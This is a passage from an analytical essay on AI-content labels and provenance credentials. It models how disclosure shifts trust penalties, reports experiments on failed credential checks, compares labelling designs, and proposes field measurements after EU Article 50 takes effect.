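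The evidence is mixed on which kind of reader is more common. Nearly half of Adena and colleagues' participants thought AI had made a press photograph on a reputable site, which looks like excessive suspicion. But they said so only when a question raised the possibility, and the vast majority of people in the stock-photograph study said little about whether the pictures were AI-made. If these findings generalise, I think marks would help most where people are already looking out for fakes, such as in political news, and do most harm where people rarely think about them, such as with decorative pictures on a company's website.

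The 10-point penalty is also an assumption. In some settings it may be close to zero, and marks would then shift little or no penalty onto anyone. Nielsen Norman Group's *When Should You Disclose AI Use?* describes a review by Licenji and Hoxha of 47 studies on AI in news. Only 10 isolated the effect of disclosure, and they found no consistent loss of trust. It also describes a game by Purcell and colleagues in which strangers decided how much real money to send each other after reading a message. Labeling the message as written with AI help reduced neither the amount they sent nor their ratings of the message sender's trustworthiness.

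Where people rate work lower because they think AI made it, provenance marks can shift that penalty onto work AI did make. This reduces bias only if that work deserves the lower rating. If AI-written news contains more errors, marks help readers doubt the right articles. But marks can increase bias in judgments of pictures. In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 817 American adults, people rated AI-generated portraits higher in quality than professional photographs of the same subjects, but disclosure lowered the rating. Anyone choosing a portrait for how it looks would judge it more accurately without the mark.

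Marks will also become less informative as AI use spreads. If AI made 90% of items and the same 60% of them carried marks, a marked item would lose 10.0 points and an unmarked one 7.8. An AI user would gain only about 2 points by hiding their use of AI, while a person who made something by hand would lose 7.8 points unless they could prove they made it.

### Failed checks and hidden readers

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, tested what happens when content credentials have gaps or errors. They showed 595 people in the US and the UK a mock Twitter feed with nine pictures and videos, and asked them to rate how much they trusted each one and whether it showed what it claimed to. Participants then rated the same posts again, this time with an icon that opened a record of each item's origin and edits.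 About half saw only normal records, while the rest saw a mixture of normal, incomplete and invalid ones.

An incomplete provenance record lowered trust in an honest news picture by 0.48 points on a five-point scale, compared with a normal record on the same picture. An invalid record lowered trust by 1.13 points on another honest news picture and by 0.81 on an unedited video that came with a false claim. These drops are 12%, 28% and 20% of the scale, compared with a typical drop of 2% to 4% for an AI label on a news article. Each drop was measured on a single post, but the gap is wide enough that a failed check on a genuine photograph probably lowers trust more than an accurate label on an AI picture.

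Normal provenance records raised trust in honest posts by 0.19 points when incomplete and invalid records appeared in the same feed. When every record was normal, the increase was 0.05 points and not significant. Normal records therefore seem to raise trust mostly by contrast with incomplete or invalid ones.

These figures give a rough limit on how often credentials can fail. In the mixed feeds, an invalid record cost an honest post 1.14 points compared with its first rating. If a share p of a newsroom's genuine pictures fail the check, the credentials raise average trust only while

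0.19 × (1 - p) > 1.14 × p,

which means that p has to stay below about 14%, or one picture in seven. Expired records and ordinary editing software can both make honest files fail, so a newsroom should measure its own rate before showing the results to readers.

Credentials worked much better on pictures spliced together to deceive. Seeing the edit history lowered participants' belief in what the pictures were meant to show by 0.8 to 0.9 points. But many people treated the status of the credentials as a judgment of the picture itself. One participant wanted to replace "incomplete credentials" with "unreliable source", and another couldn't tell whether "invalid" meant that the picture had failed the check or that the check itself had gone wrong. Changing the icon or the name of the credentials made no significant difference to trust or understanding.

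AI raters may react to marks that people don't see. A model can't detect a text watermark without the key, but content credentials are attached to the file, and software that passes a file's details to a model might include them. Popov's raters lowered their scores when the only thing crediting AI was a filename, and an author whose credentials had the same effect would have no way to know. The main experiments on AI raters used written labels, statements and filenames, so the size of any such effect is unknown. An author who strips the credentials would avoid it and still benefit from the models' tendency to favor AI-written text.

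### Comparing designs

The table uses the same feed of 1,000 items to compare how the penalty falls under different designs. It again assumes that 40% of items are AI-generated and that the penalty is 10 points. Designs with marks cover 60% of AI items, and in designs with credentials for human work, half of the human items have one.

| Design | AI item with a mark | AI item without a mark | Human item without a credential | Human item with a credential |
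|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks, or marks withheld from raters | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Visible marks on AI work | 9.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Marks on request, one viewer in ten looks | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Credentials for human work only | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Visible marks and human credentials | 9.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

**Credentials for human work** help the people who have them at the expense of people who don't. A photographer with an old camera loses 5.7 points instead of 4.0, because readers now have a reason to wonder why the picture has no credential. There is little evidence that people value such credentials. Pipeline Mag describes an experiment by Yang, Liu, He and Chu in which 276 people saw a product page for a power bank or a perfume. An "AI-generated" watermark made the power bank's picture seem less authentic, though the drop wasn't significant across both products.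 A "human-generated" watermark had no significant effect on any of the impressions they measured. In Adena and colleagues' experiment, crediting the photograph to the press agency did little to persuade people that it was real.

A promise that people made a picture is also hard to keep as the picture changes hands. Juniper (2026) points out in *“Always AI-free” says iStock* that the stock-photo site promises that people made every image in its library, then encourages customers to change those images with its own AI tools. A credential that records each edit would be more reliable after such changes than a general promise.

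**Graded labels** are the one design here that could lower the total penalty as well as move it. Suppose that 300 of the 400 AI items are human work that AI only polished, which readers would mark down by 3 points if they knew, and that AI generated the other 100, which they would mark down by 10. If a plain label makes readers assume full automation, and every AI item carries it, the average loss across the feed is 4.0 points. With accurate graded labels it is

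(300 × 3 + 100 × 10) / 1,000 = 1.9 points.

Readers seem to think plain labels cover more than they do. One participant in Adena and colleagues' study thought the caption under the AI picture meant that AI had also written the article. LeeYouk interviewed a creator who expected this kind of mistake. The creator had used AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout, but didn't disclose it for fear that viewers would think the whole post was AI-made and scroll past.

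More detailed disclosure doesn't always help the person who provides it. LeeYouk cites research in which readers said they preferred detailed disclosures from news outlets, but those disclosures led them to check sources more often and lowered their trust and subscriptions. The stated reason for using AI may matter as much as the amount. Li and Lu found that people reacted better to AI-generated news pictures when the outlet said it was protecting someone's privacy than when it said it was saving money, but they still trusted the outlet less than when it used photographs. Graded labels also depend on creators' honesty, because a watermark can't distinguish text that AI translated from text it made up, and creators have a reason to choose "polished" over "generated".

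**Marks shown only on request** change little for most viewers, because few will look. In Feng and colleagues' study, some participants said they would have missed the icon without the introduction they were given. This design suits people who need to investigate, such as journalists and fact-checkers, and it avoids publicly marking honest files as "incomplete". But viewers who don't check can still be fooled by a convincing fake, and under EU law this design can't replace the visible label on a deepfake.

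**Withholding marks from raters** makes most sense when the raters can judge the work itself, as reviewers of papers often can. It also suits choices about appearance, such as the choice between portraits in *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures*. Raters may still suspect AI use, so a contest or journal that withholds marks should also avoid asking its judges to guess who used AI, since guessing led Akpinar and colleagues' readers to look for signs of it.

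The best way to disclose AI use depends on the content. A picture used as evidence of an event needs a visible label because viewers can't check the event themselves. For a decorative picture, provenance credentials available on request would probably be enough. For writing, labels that show how much the AI did seem better than a plain "AI-generated" label, if authors face some risk when they understate the AI's role.

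### Field data now that Article 50 applies

The most useful number to track is the share of people who think a real, unmarked photograph is AI-made. Adena and colleagues found that it was 47.2% in Britain in 2025. If marks reduce suspicion of human work, that share should fall more in EU countries than elsewhere as labels spread. Detecting a drop from 47% to 42% would take about 1,550 people in each round of the survey. The question should include an "unsure" option, and a separate group should rate the photograph without being asked about AI, to show whether suspicion affects ratings when nobody prompts it.

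Platforms could test whether labels add to the total penalty or only move it from some posts to others. A platform could show labels to a random half of its EU viewers, on content where the law lets it choose, and compare how the two halves treat labelled posts and, more importantly, unlabelled ones. If labelled posts lost as much as unlabelled posts gained, labels would only be moving the penalty, but if unlabelled posts gained nothing, labels would be adding to it. Adena and colleagues call for newsroom and platform experiments that measure clicks and cancelled subscriptions, which would also show whether the effects last beyond a first look.

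Comparing the EU with other regions is less reliable because some companies mark their output worldwide, platforms labelled AI content before August 2026, and news about the law may have made Europeans more suspicious. Researchers can also look for a change when the grace period ends on 2 December, although it will be harder to detect because some companies will have complied early.

Researchers should also repeat the audit of platform labels every few months and record the labeling rates for ordinary AI pictures and deepfakes separately. If the rate for ordinary pictures rises while the rate for deepfakes stays near 33%, the labels will mostly be on honest users' pictures. Newsrooms and camera makers could publish how often genuine files come back as incomplete or invalid, to compare with the limit of about one in seven.

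AI raters are easy to test without help from platforms. A journal, employer or shop could run the same files through its AI rater with and without their content credentials and compare the scores. If the scores differ, the rater is responding to credentials that weren't meant for it, and removing them from its input would solve the problem.
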